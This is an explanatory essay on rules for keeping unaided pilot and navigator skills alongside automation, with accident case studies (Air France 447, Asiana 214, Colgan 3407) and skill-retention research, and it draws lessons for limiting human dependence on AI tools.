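# Requirements to keep unaided skills in aviation and navigation, and what they imply for limits on AI dependence

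## What a requirement to keep an unaided skill consists of

Airline pilots and ships' navigators have worked for decades with machines that do much of their job and nearly always do it well. When a machine fails, someone has to do the work by hand. Aviation regulators, airlines and navies have therefore had to decide how much unaided skill their people must keep, and some have set written requirements. An unaided skill is the ability to do a task to a stated standard with the automation, or an AI system, switched off.

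Employers now face the same question about AI. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards of artificial intelligence*, a scoping review of workplace hazards, describes a concern familiar to airlines. People who rely on an AI system get fewer chances to remember, reason and decide for themselves, and may be unready to take over when the system fails or gives a wrong answer. That is a reason to act, but it doesn't settle how much dependence is too much or who should decide.

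In the US, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, writes the rules, and each airline writes a policy for its own crews. The captain then decides on each flight whether anyone flies by hand. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular for airlines, leaves that decision to the captain's judgement of the weather, the traffic, the time of day and the crew's experience. A captain who always finds a reason to leave the autopilot on gets little practice, even if the airline's policy permits hand flying.

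### The equipment

An autopilot flies the aircraft to targets that the pilots have set, in the simplest case a heading and an altitude. *Automated Flight Control*, a chapter of the FAA's handbook on modern cockpit electronics, describes what happens when a pilot selects a turn to due west. The system first compares the present heading and bank with the target. It then works out which way and how far to turn, picks a bank angle (usually 30 degrees or less), and sends commands to the servos, the electric devices that move the control surfaces. An autothrottle adjusts engine power to hold a speed.

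The flight director uses speed, altitude, heading and navigation data to calculate how much the aircraft should pitch and roll. It displays the result as command bars on the attitude indicator, the instrument that shows pitch and bank against an artificial horizon. The autopilot carries out these commands when it is on, and when it is off the pilot can follow them by hand by keeping the aircraft symbol lined up with the bars. A pilot who does this moves the controls but does not have to work out how much to pitch and roll.

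The flight management computer, which the FAA calls the flight management system, supports both. Pilots program or upload the route, and the computer gives the autopilot a path to follow from just after take-off until landing.

The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation* (2016), an audit of the FAA, describes four levels of automation use. In full auto-flight, the aircraft follows the programmed route with autopilot and autothrottle on. In tactical auto-flight, both stay on, but the pilots dial in changes of heading, speed and altitude. At the manual level, the pilot flies by hand, following the flight director, while the autothrottle controls the speed. At the lowest level, the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director are all off, and the pilot flies by hand from the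 basic instruments, which is called raw-data flying.

These levels are useful as an introduction but are a poor basis for a rule. The FAA advises airlines not to define levels rigidly, apart from "everything on" and "everything off", because pilots select the devices independently. For example, a pilot can switch off the flight director and the autopilot but keep the autothrottle on, a combination that the Inspector General's scheme leaves out. The official definition of manual flight is also broad. It covers any flying in which the pilot physically controls pitch, roll, yaw (the swing of the nose left or right) or thrust, even if some automation is still on. In one of the FAA's examples, the flight director and the autopilot are both on and only the autothrottle is off. A pilot could therefore meet a requirement for hours of "manual flight" without ever steering the aircraft by hand.

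Navigation at sea uses a simpler pair of tools. One is a satellite positioning receiver, which computes its position from differences in the arrival times of radio signals from several satellites in known orbits. The signals are faint when they arrive, so an opponent can jam them or broadcast false ones.

A sextant is a hand-held instrument for measuring the angle between the horizon and the sun, the moon or a star. With the exact time and a printed almanac, a navigator can turn each angle into a line on the chart that passes through the ship's position. The ship is where two or more of these lines cross. The method needs a clear sky, a visible horizon and a fair amount of practice, but it doesn't need any outside signal.

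### Four forms of threshold, and one alternative

A reliance threshold is a stated point at which dependence on a tool counts as too great and triggers a response. Setting one requires choosing what to measure, what value triggers the response, and what the response is. The forms below differ mainly in what they measure. The examples are invented, and all involve flying an approach to a runway by raw data.

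| Form | What it sets | Invented example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competence floor | How well people must perform without the tool | Twice a year, in a simulator, each pilot flies the approach within 10 knots of the target speed or returns to training |
| Practice quota | How much unaided work people must do | Each pilot flies four such approaches a month, and the airline books simulator time for anyone who falls short |
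| Recency rule | How long people may go without the task before a privilege lapses | A pilot who has flown no such approach for 60 days may not take the controls with passengers aboard until he has flown one in a simulator |
| Cap on use of the tool | How much of the work the tool may do | Each pilot uses the flight director on at most 80 percent of approaches, and the airline restricts its use for anyone over the limit |

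A competence floor directly measures the skill the authority wants. It also takes the most work, because someone has to design the test, run it and defend the pass mark. The FAA's statement that pilots must be proficient enough to fly by hand at any time, even for an entire flight, has the form of a competence floor, but it gives no tolerance in knots or feet, so that has to come from the examiner's standard.

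Quotas are easier to administer because anyone can count hours. They rest on the assumption that a given amount of practice keeps the skill, and the FAA tells airlines to avoid them unless validated scientific evidence supports the number. Its example of a quota to avoid is a minimum of ten hours of manual flying a month. The Inspector General reports an FAA estimate that automation is in use for 90 percent of flight time. At that average, a pilot who flies 80 hours a month has eight hours without automation, so a ten-hour quota would require two more. Without further evidence, an airline can't tell whether those two hours help preserve the skill, or whether three hours in total would have been enough.

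A recency rule requires a person to have performed a task recently, sometimes only once, and failure to meet it has an automatic consequence. For US airlines, *Pilot qualification*, a section of the federal regulations published on eCFR, bars an airline from using a pilot who has not made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the preceding 90 days. Those made in an approved simulator count. The rule is simple to apply but a fairly crude measure of unaided skill, because it does not require the flight director to be off during the landings.

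The cap is equivalent to a quota of unaided work only if everyone does the same amount of work. Under the 80 percent cap in the table, a short-haul pilot with twenty approaches a month has to fly at least four by raw data, while a long-haul pilot with four approaches has to fly only one. The cap therefore requires the least unaided flying from the pilots who already get the least practice, which is probably the opposite of what its author would intend.

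Some rules limit the use of cockpit automation for reasons other than preserving skill. The Inspector General describes one that bars the use of autopilot below 500 feet after take-off, unless the aircraft's manual gives a lower height and the FAA has approved it. In an aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet a minute, the rule requires only fifteen seconds of hand flying. It is meant to keep the equipment's use safe, so it isn't a precedent for requiring pilots to preserve a skill.

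Instead of setting any of these thresholds, an authority can buy a technical backup, a second system that is independent of the first and takes over when it fails. For the approach in the table, that might be a second autopilot with its own sensors and power supply. On a ship, it might be an inertial navigation system, which works out position from the vessel's own measured movements. A second satellite receiver would not be independent enough to protect against jamming, because the same jamming would block both receivers.

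A good backup removes much of the reason for keeping the skill, and it competes with training for the same money and time. Institutions have changed their minds about whether to prefer the backup or the training. The US Naval Academy, for example, stopped teaching celestial navigation and later brought it back.

### Losing a skill and never having had it

People can fail an unaided test for two quite different reasons. Skill decay is the loss of a skill once held, through lack of practice. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled the results of 53 articles on it. They found almost no loss immediately after training and a loss of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without use. (A standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average.)

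A far larger analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), drew on 457 reports about skills with a physical component. It estimated that accuracy declined by 0.08 standard deviations a month, with half of the original gain gone after about six and a half months. At that rate, accuracy would fall by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation over 90 days of complete disuse. Such estimates can help a regulator choose the interval for a recency rule.

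That figure is only a rough guide for pilots. It averages over many different tasks, and it describes people who stopped doing them altogether, whereas a pilot who uses an autopilot still does parts of the job every week.

Non-acquisition means that a person never learned the skill because the tool was there from the start. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, calls this "never-skilling" and distinguishes it from "deskilling", the loss of a capability that a clinician already has. He adds "mis-skilling", in which a clinician absorbs the tool's errors into later reasoning.

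While an AI tool is working, it is hard to see that its user has not learned the skill. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which learners are randomly assigned to train with or without a good AI assistant. The assisted group should improve faster and score higher throughout training, but may well do worse than the unassisted group if the assistant is then removed, as it would be in a breakdown. This was a prediction, and in 2024 Macnamara and colleagues knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' own skill. Two years later, Greengrass cited emerging evidence that successful assisted performance can conceal poorer performance afterwards.

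Macnamara and colleagues also argue that experts may not notice that their skills have decayed. Someone who has stopped doing a task knows he is out of practice, but a surgeon who operates every week with an AI assistant has no such cue, because the operations keep going well. If they are right, a threshold that relies on people to report that they are rusty will trigger late or not at all.

The choice of threshold depends on whether people have lost the skill or never learned it. Recency rules and practice quotas suit only people who have already learned the skill and need to maintain it. Someone who never learned it may just repeat the same mistakes while flying four approaches a month, and a short refresher can't replace the missing training. That person needs a full course, taken with the tool off. A competence floor detects both problems, but the score alone doesn't show which one a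 person has, so the examiner also has to know how the person trained.

### Rules and advice

Much of what people call a mandate in this field is advice. The 90-day rule on take-offs and landings is a binding federal regulation. Guidance only makes recommendations, which an airline may decline or meet in another way. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* is guidance, and its first page states that the contents "do not have the force and effect of law". The agency's safety alerts, some of which deal with manual flying, are also guidance. The FAA's *Safety Alerts for Operators (SAFOs)* describes an alert as an information tool that educates and makes recommendations.

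Guidance can still influence what airlines do. The FAA presents its circular as an acceptable way, but not the only way, to comply with the regulations. An airline that follows it can cite it to an inspector instead of having to justify an alternative. Companies have also complained that guidance can become mandatory in practice. AIN's *NATA Says SAFO Should Not Be Mandatory* (2007) reports that the National Air Transportation Association, a trade body, objected in a letter to the FAA that the wording of safety alerts might lead some inspectors to treat them as compulsory.

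A single document can also contain both kinds of statement. Most sentences in *Flightpath Management* use "should", but the one on being able to fly by hand at any time uses "must", and its footnote cites the binding training regulations. Anyone using aviation as a precedent therefore has to trace the particular sentence to its source. The FAA requires pilots to be able to fly by hand, but it does not require airlines to set a monthly amount of hand flying and comes close to advising against it.

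### The order of the work

An authority setting such a requirement has to take several steps, each of which depends on the one before. It first has to establish the hazard by showing that people who relied on the tool have had accidents when they had to manage without it. It then has to find out which skills fade, because a job such as flying involves many skills, and practice at one may do little for another. For each skill that fades, it can then decide whether to preserve the skill or provide a technical backup instead. If it preserves the skill, it has to choose a form of threshold, a value for it, the consequence of not meeting it, and whether to issue it as a rule or as advice. Finally, someone has to switch the tool off and check whether people can still do the work.

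## Establishing the hazard from accident investigations

An investigator must make several inferences to conclude that a crew depended too much on automation. The flight recorders measure what the aircraft did and which controls the pilots moved. The investigator compares this with what a competent crew would have done, searches the training records for an explanation of the difference, and may then attribute it to years of letting the autopilot fly. That attribution is largely a matter of judgement, because nothing on board measures how much skill a pilot has lost.

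People often cite the crashes of Air France 447 and Colgan Air 3407 in 2009 and Asiana 214 in 2013 as evidence that airline pilots rely too much on automation. The three crashes support that conclusion to quite different degrees.

### Air France 447

On the evening of 31 May 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people aboard. It crashed into the Atlantic less than four hours later. The fullest account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French authority that investigates civil air accidents. Its investigators waited almost two years for the recorders, which lay with the wreckage 3,900 metres down. The recorders held some 1,300 parameters of flight data and two hours of cockpit sound.

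Ice crystals probably blocked the aircraft's pitot probes while it was cruising in cloud at 35,000 feet. These small tubes measure the pressure of the oncoming air, which the computers use to calculate speed. The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the autopilot and the autothrust (Airbus's name for the autothrottle) disconnected. The flight controls also dropped from "normal law" to "alternate law", a fallback mode without the usual automatic protection against a stall. In a stall, the angle at which the wing meets the air (the angle of attack) is too steep, and the wing loses much of its lift. The pilot recovers by lowering the nose.

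The captain had left the cockpit for his rest about eight minutes earlier. The copilot in the right-hand seat was flying, and a second copilot in the left-hand seat was monitoring.

| Time (UTC) | Altitude | Events |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2:10:05 | 35,000 ft | The autopilot and then the autothrust disconnect. The flying pilot takes the controls and raises the nose. The stall warning sounds twice, briefly. |
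| 2:10:16 | Climbing | The monitoring pilot announces that they have lost the speeds. The nose rises to 11 degrees within ten seconds. He then asks the flying pilot several times to descend. |
| 2:10:36 | About 37,000 ft | The left-hand speed display is correct again, at 223 knots. The aircraft has lost about 50 knots. |
| 2:10:51 | Peaks soon afterwards at about 38,000 ft | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds. The thrust levers go to the take-off setting, and the flying pilot keeps raising the nose. |
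| 2:11:42 | About 35,000 ft | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. The speed readings become invalid and the stall warning stops. |
| About 2:12:17 | Falling | The flying pilot lowers the nose. The angle of attack decreases, the speed readings return, and so does the stall warning. |
| 2:13:32 | Approaching 10,000 ft | The flying pilot calls out the altitude. Soon afterwards both copilots are moving their sidesticks at once. |
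| 2:14:28 | Sea level | The aircraft hits the water with its nose 16 degrees up. |

The sequence took four minutes and 23 seconds. The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds and had recovered before the long stall warning began. However, the flying pilot was looking at the right-hand display, and the recorder did not store its readings, so nobody knows the exact speed he saw during the climb.

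The return of the stall warning at about 2:12:17 also makes it hard to blame the crew's handling alone. Lowering the nose was the correct action, but it brought the warning back after half a minute of silence. A pilot who had not recognised the stall could easily have concluded that he was making things worse.

The BEA summarised the accident as a succession of events. First, the speed readings became inconsistent, and then control inputs destabilised the flight path. The crew did not connect the loss of speed readings with the procedure for it. The monitoring pilot was late to notice the deviation from the flight path, and the flying pilot did not correct it enough. Finally, the crew did not recognise the approaching stall or, later, the stall itself. This list does not include excessive reliance on automation, so a reader has to infer that explanation for why the crew flew as they did.

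### Whether the crew had lost the skill or never learned it

The training records in the BEA's report only partly show how much the copilot at the controls had practiced flying by hand. He had 2,936 flight hours, 807 of them on the A330 and A340. In the previous six months he had flown 368 hours and made 16 landings, or one for every 23 hours in the air. That gave him few chances to fly by hand, mostly near the ground.

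The other copilot had not landed an A330 since 9 March, so he flew the outward leg to Rio, a few days before the accident, to get the recent experience his rating required. The crew complied with the recency rule, but this did not prepare them for the stall at 38,000 feet, because a landing does not exercise stall recovery.

Both copilots had also practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator, one in December 2008 and the other in February 2009. This was only four to six months before the accident, so skill decay is not the obvious explanation. The exercises had not covered high altitude, and the BEA listed the absence of any high-altitude training in manual handling and in the unreliable-airspeed procedure among the factors that explain the accident. An airliner behaves differently in the thin air at cruising altitude, where the margin between a normal speed and a stall is much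 narrower than it is after take-off.

The captain, by contrast, had taken an Airbus A320 course at the French airline Air Inter in 1997 that included a session on unreliable airspeed with a study of flight at 35,000 feet. An earlier course for the A300 had included a stall from level flight at 33,000 feet. What he learned could have decayed over twelve years or more. But when he returned to the cockpit, the stall was fully developed and the warning had just stopped, so his failure to diagnose it in under three minutes is weak evidence of what he remembered.

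For the copilots, never having learned the skill explains more than having lost it. The copilot who was flying may be a partial exception. He had held a glider licence since 2001, and glider pilots practise stalls, so he had once known how to recover from one in a light aircraft. We can't tell from the records whether he had lost that skill or whether it had never carried over to an airliner in the cruise.

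The BEA made 41 recommendations, and those on training fit this reading. It asked the European regulator to require regular exercises in hand-flying the approach to a stall and the recovery, including at high altitude. It also asked for practice in all the fallback control laws and for simulator scenarios with an element of surprise. An airline could not have met these requests by letting its pilots hand-fly more approaches in good weather.

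In May 2026, a Paris appeals court found Air France and Airbus guilty of manslaughter over the crash, according to the Associated Press' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026). The court overturned their 2023 acquittal and fined each company the maximum of 225,000 euros. Both companies said they would appeal.

### Asiana 214

Asiana 214 is a better example of dependence on automation, although the pilot had switched the autopilot off. The Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco on 6 July 2013 in clear weather, and the crew was making a visual approach, in which pilots judge the descent largely by looking at the runway. The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* sets out the sequence. (The NTSB is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the US.)

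Five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was well above the proper glidepath. To descend faster, the flying pilot selected an autopilot mode called "flight level change speed". The aircraft was below the altitude set in the autopilot, so the autopilot started to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. That put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it no longer controls the speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

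At 500 feet the aircraft was at the correct speed of 137 knots but slowing quickly. Its engines were still at idle, and it was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of the required 700 or so. Either sign should have prompted the crew to go around (abandon the approach and climb away). The crew noticed they were low and slow at about 200 feet but did not start the go-around until below 100 feet, too late for the aircraft to climb away. It struck the seawall short of the runway, and three of the 291 passengers died.

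The crew had been struggling with the descent for some miles, so handling contributed to the accident. But the flying pilot's decisive mistake was to misunderstand the automation and switch off the automatic speed control without knowing it. The mistake became fatal because the crew then failed to watch the speed. The NTSB attributed this poor monitoring to expectancy, workload, fatigue and "automation reliance".

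Reliance is thus one explanation among four for one part of the probable cause. It sounded more important when the Board presented its findings. *NTSB*, a 2014 report by Military & Aerospace Electronics, quotes the acting chairman, Christopher Hart, as saying that the crew "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted". The lack of understanding matters for anyone writing a threshold, because a pilot who misunderstands the autothrottle needs better instruction in it. The NTSB listed inadequate documentation by Boeing and inadequate training by Asiana as contributing factors.

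A quota of manual flying would have been a poor safeguard here, since the pilot flew the last minutes with the autopilot off, and that time would have counted towards the quota. The NTSB also found that he lacked adequate training in planning and flying visual approaches, which again suggests that he had never fully acquired the skill.

### Colgan Air 3407

Colgan Air 3407, a Bombardier Q400 turboprop, crashed on 12 February 2009 during a night approach to Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people aboard and one on the ground. *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010), the NTSB's full investigation report, rules out the simplest explanations. The pilots held the required qualifications, and the wreckage showed no sign that the engines, the structure or the ice protection had failed.

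According to the FAA's *Bombardier DHC-8-400*, a summary of the accident's lessons, the aircraft was at first too high and too fast. The crew reduced power and lowered the landing gear to slow down, but then let the speed fall too far. Sumwalt (2010), a member of the NTSB's board, writes in *The anatomy of an accident* that the pilots had talked almost continuously throughout the flight, mostly about matters unrelated to it, and that the conversation had displaced the approach briefing and two checklists.

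The Q400 gives two warnings of low speed. A red and black bar rises from the bottom of the speed scale. If the speed falls to the top of the bar, a device called the stick shaker vibrates the control column. When the stick shaker activated, the captain pulled the column back. He should have lowered the nose and added power. The aircraft stalled, and he did not recover it.

In this accident, the pilots failed to monitor their airspeed and then mishandled the aircraft. Misunderstanding of the automation did not play a comparable part. The autopilot was holding the altitude while the speed fell, which may have made the loss of speed easier to miss. But the pilots had set the power themselves, and their conversation could have distracted them in an aircraft without an autopilot too. Distraction explains the lapse in monitoring at least as well as reliance on the automation does.

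The captain's reaction to the stick shaker is strong evidence that his unaided skill was poor, but weak evidence of the cause. A regulator can act without knowing the cause, and US authorities did tighten their training rules after the crash. But more unaided flying would have helped the captain only if he had once known the correct reaction.

### The working group's count

Three accidents can't show how common a problem is. The most ambitious attempt to count is the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group's *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013). Two US bodies that bring the FAA together with the industry set up the group, whose members came from regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots' unions and universities. They reviewed:

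- 26 accidents and 20 major incidents worldwide, using the official investigation reports
- 734 reports that US pilots and controllers had submitted voluntarily about incidents
- data from 9,155 ordinary flights, on which trained observers had recorded what the crews did
- interviews with eleven operators, six manufacturers and one training organisation

Investigators identified a manual-handling error as a factor in over 60 percent of the 26 accidents. The errors included inappropriate stall recovery, failure to take manual control after the autopilot or autothrottle disconnected, and overcontrolling once the autopilot was off. In over half of the accidents, the group classed the pilots as "out of the control loop", meaning not ready to take over. In roughly a quarter, pilots were overconfident in the automation.

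The group considered only accidents whose final reports were available by July 2009, so none of the three crashes above is in its sample. Similar weaknesses therefore appeared in two separate sets of accidents, which makes it harder to dismiss Air France 447 as a freak event.

The 60 percent figure needs more care than it usually gets, because the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group selected accidents involving its own subject, the systems for controlling the flight path. The group warned that its percentages do not represent how often these errors occur in accidents generally. Its definition of a manual-handling error is also broad. It includes deviations in height and speed while hand-flying, missing a taxiway, setting the wrong flaps and choosing the wrong power setting. Some of these have little to do with unaided flying skill.

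The figure also doesn't show why the pilots made the errors. The group relied on what the original investigators had written and did not reanalyse the accidents. It noted that investigators usually cannot reconstruct a crew's intentions, decisions or use of automated systems with much confidence. Handling errors tended to occur in the same accidents as inadequate training, poor crew coordination and poor understanding of the automation, so even a careful reader can't easily separate the effect of skill decay from the effects of these other problems.

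The interviews are even weaker evidence. Almost every group of interviewees mentioned a possible decline in manual skill, but few could offer direct evidence, because airlines do not usually collect data on it. The shared worry of so many experienced people is some evidence of a decline, but it may have come from reading about the same accidents.

### Automation's safety record and the missing denominator

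Automation has probably prevented many more accidents than dependence on it has caused. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group credited automated systems with a significant part in making commercial aviation the safest it had ever been. By 2007 the fatality rate in US commercial flying had fallen by 83 percent, exceeding the 80 percent target that an industry and government team set in 1998. Terrain warning systems helped make it much rarer for crews to fly a working aircraft into the ground. When US Airways 1549 lost both engines and ditched in the Hudson River in 2009, automatic protection against too high an angle of attack helped the captain. Air France 447 had lost that protection when its controls switched to alternate law.

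Any argument from accidents faces a serious objection. As automation removes the accidents it is good at preventing, a growing share of those that remain will be ones in which it failed or the crew misunderstood it, even if pilots' unaided skills have not declined. A regulator who reads only accident reports could therefore mistake a successful technology for a growing danger.

How much automation contributed is uncertain, because engines, procedures, simulators and crew training all improved over the same period. Even if the contribution was large, the objection only rules out removing the autopilot, which neither the BEA nor the NTSB proposed. It doesn't settle how much unaided skill pilots should keep while using it. A pilot can fly every trip on autopilot and still practise stall recovery in a simulator twice a year, without losing any of the autopilot's benefits.

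To decide whether such practice is worth requiring, a regulator needs to know how often automation fails and a crew has to cope, including the times the crew copes well. Suppose that airliners have 1,000 such failures a year and one ends in a crash. The other 999 crews may have flown competently, in which case the crash was exceptional and the training system is mostly working. But if 500 of them lost control for a while and recovered by luck, the crash reflects a widespread weakness. The accident report would be the same in both cases, because investigators study the crew that crashed.

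Some data exist on how often crews face malfunctions on ordinary flights. Observers recorded an aircraft malfunction on 20 percent of these flights, which would be about 1,800 of the 9,155. Malfunctions were a factor in over half of the major incidents that the group reviewed but only 15 percent of the accidents, and the group regarded those incidents as cases in which the pilots had dealt with the malfunction successfully. This is good evidence that crews cope with most failures, but weaker evidence about unaided flying, because most malfunctions on ordinary flights presumably leave the autopilot working.

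Other crews who lost their speed readings in the cruise are a closer comparison for Air France 447. The BEA studied such events on the A330 and A340, and none of the others ended in a crash. So losing the autopilot and the speed readings together did not usually lead to disaster, even for pilots who spent their working lives with the same automation. But the BEA also found that crews in these events had repeatedly failed to apply the procedure for lost airspeed, which their training was supposed to have taught them, and that neither the airline nor the authorities had noticed and corrected this.

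The observed flights show a similar pattern for the go-around, which the Asiana crew began too late. Crews landed anyway after 97 percent of unstable approaches, and most of those landings stayed within all limits. On this evidence, the Asiana crew's decision to continue at 500 feet was normal, although its result was unusual. Crews went around in the other 3 percent of cases, and 98 percent of those go-arounds exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. None of these flights would have appeared in an accident file, but they indicate that pilots, who seldom fly go-arounds, find them hard to fly accurately.

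Even these figures don't show that automation caused the inaccuracy. A go-around is difficult in any case because the aircraft is light, the power is high, and the crew has to level off soon after starting to climb. Finding the cause would require comparing pilots who practise it by hand with pilots who don't. The working group observed that very few sources record what pilots do well, so a regulator can't expect to find that comparison in existing files. Researchers have had to create failures themselves, for instance by giving airline crews unreliable airspeed readings in a simulator and scoring how they fly.

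## Finding out which skills fade

The most direct way to find out whether a skill fades is to train people to a known standard, stop them practising and test them again later. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) did this for instrument flying, in which the pilot controls and navigates the aircraft using its instruments, without seeing outside. Later researchers on pilots' skills still use their study as a starting point.

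*The Doing*, Gawron's (2019) review of research on skill retention, describes a simulator study in which one group had five training trials and the other had ten. Neither group then flew for four months. At the retest, the trainees could still control the aircraft. They had become less accurate on some measures, but not by enough to matter in operation. They had forgotten much more of the procedures, and emergency procedures were among the worst affected.

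Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, use this result to separate two kinds of skill. Hand-eye skills are scanning the instruments and moving the controls. Cognitive skills include recalling the steps of a procedure, tracking which remain, picturing where the aircraft is, doing mental arithmetic and recognising that something is abnormal.

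Feedback may explain much of the difference. A pilot holding an altitude sees each error on the altimeter and corrects it, so even a pilot who is out of practice ends up near the target. But a pilot who forgets a step in a procedure may see nothing wrong until much later. The pooled analysis by Arthur and colleagues fits this explanation. Ebbatson's doctoral thesis, *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009), reports their finding that complex, mainly mental tasks performed without continuous feedback are likely to decay faster than simple, mainly physical tasks performed with it.

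A 1972 study of simulated spaceflight gives some idea of how quickly skills fade. Sitterley and Berge, whose work Gawron also reviews, tested people on controlling a vehicle from launch to orbit and on emergency procedures. Vehicle control got only moderately worse during the first three months without practice, but performance on emergency procedures was much worse after one month and dropped sharply again at four.

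One warm-up run improved the participants' performance, and five brought it back to the trained standard. Such quick recovery makes refresher training less expensive, but it doesn't help a crew in an emergency, who get no warm-up. A test for this purpose should therefore score the first attempt, without a briefing, and record separately how long the person takes to recover.

In a 1976 review of research on flying skills, Prophet concluded that control tasks and procedures are learned and retained in much the same way if they are equally well organised. If he was right, procedures fade faster partly because many of them are arbitrary lists, and an airline could slow the loss by redesigning its procedures so that each step follows from the one before.

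Prophet also concluded that the amount people forget depends mostly on the time away and very little on how skilled they were at the start. Suppose two pilots score 95 and 80 after training, and each loses 15 points over a long break. If the pass mark is 75, the first still passes with 80, but the second fails with 65. Extra initial training doesn't slow the loss in this example, but it gives the first pilot a larger margin above the pass mark.

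### Airline pilots without the flight computer

Airline pilots seldom go four months without flying, and they have two chances to practice the tasks they leave to the automation. They can occasionally switch it off, and procedures require them to check what it does the rest of the time. Casner and colleagues studied whether this is enough to keep pilots' skills from fading.

Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, seven captains and nine first officers, volunteered for the study and were paid by the hour. They had flown 17,844 hours on average, 73 percent of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which leaves about 4,800 hours without one. All sixteen said they had received considerable training in raw-data flying and radio-beacon navigation when they learned to fly, so by their own account they had once had these skills.

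Each pilot spent about five hours in a NASA simulator, flying around Memphis airport, which was new to most of them. Another 747 pilot, working for the researchers, sat in the other seat and carried out routine tasks on request. Unlike a real colleague, he did not point out mistakes or suggest solutions.

The first part tested hand-eye skills. The pilots flew a programmed route with the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle on, then by hand with the flight director and autothrottle, and then by hand from raw data. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or when the course-deviation needle reached the end of its scale.

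During the arrival, pilots missed 2 percent of their assigned altitudes with the autopilot on and 10 percent when flying by hand, whether they followed the flight director or used raw data. They missed 8 percent of their assigned speeds on autopilot, 23 percent with the flight director and 15 percent on raw data. None of these differences was statistically significant. On the raw-data approach, one of the sixteen pilots drifted off the runway centreline and two left the glidepath. The pilots recognised the deviations quickly and went around.

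Hand flying was clearly worse during one maneuver, the missed approach, in which the crew climbs away from a runway they cannot see. Pilots missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one hand-flown condition and 2 of 32 in the other. The paper's table lists the higher figure under raw data, but its text lists it under the flight director, so it is unclear which display made the difference. The result still shows that experienced pilots struggled with speed in a busy phase of flight.

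In the navigation test, pilots used VOR, a system of ground beacons, instead of the flight management computer. The pilot tunes the receiver to a beacon, selects a course to or from it, and follows a needle that shows whether the aircraft is left or right of that course. Without the computer, the pilot has to notice when the aircraft reaches each point, look up the next leg on the chart and set the equipment for it.

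| Navigation task without the computer | Errors |
| --- | --- |
| Tune the beacon | 1 of 16 pilots |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 pilots |
| Hold or reach the assigned altitudes | 5 of 32 assignments |
| Hold the assigned speeds | 0 of 32 assignments |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 pilots |
| Identify the missed approach point | 7 of 16 pilots |
| Stay above the minimum altitude for the approach | 3 of 16 pilots |
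| Fly the published heading after the missed approach | 6 of 16 pilots |

Only one pilot got through the arrival, approach and missed approach without any of these errors. The five altitude errors averaged 4,686 feet, because four pilots never started a descent to an altitude they had read on the chart and said aloud.

Nearly all of them could still work the VOR receiver, but they failed to keep track of where the aircraft was and what had to happen next, which the computer normally does for them. Errors in one task also led to errors in another. Seven pilots made errors at the missed approach point, where a crew that still can't see the runway has to climb away. The four who had not set the final approach course passed two nautical miles or more to the east of that point. The other three announced it at least three nautical miles too early or too late.

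### Three instrument failures

The researchers then switched off the system that normally announces instrument failures and made instruments fail without telling the pilots. In the first two cases, only the pilot's own instrument was wrong, and a correct one was available elsewhere in the cockpit. In the third, they blocked the pressure system that feeds the airspeed indicators, so all the airspeed readings were wrong but agreed with one another.

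| Failure | Remarked that something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altimeter lags | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left the assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator is off | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 left the assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings are false | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 reached the stall warning |

The pilots were good at noticing trouble but much worse at dealing with it in time. All five pilots who did not cross-check the altimeter left their altitude, but so did seven of the eleven who cross-checked it. This suggests that the seven checked too late or did not act on what they saw.

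Fifteen of the sixteen pilots also eventually realized that their airspeed reading was false, but fifteen triggered the stick shaker. Fourteen responded to the first warning correctly by lowering the nose, the opposite of what the Colgan captain did. Only five added power. Half the pilots had at most two stall warnings before they resolved the problem, and the other half had four to thirteen.

This resembles Air France 447 more closely than most simulator exercises do. In some ways it is a harder test, because the Air France crew's readings disagreed with each other, which was a sign that something was wrong. The simulator crews' reactions make it less likely that experienced airline pilots typically pull back in a stall, but they also suggest that many would struggle to control an aircraft if they couldn't trust its airspeed readings.

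The usual practice did not appear to help. Seven pilots said their airline's recurrent training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument indications, but they did no better than the other nine on any of the three failures. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may rehearse a few familiar faults, so pilots learn to recognise those faults but not how to investigate an unfamiliar one.

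### The link with mind-wandering

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally, or something unrelated. They reported unrelated thoughts 20 percent of the time with full automation, 11.7 percent when hand-flying with the flight director, and 6.9 percent on raw data.

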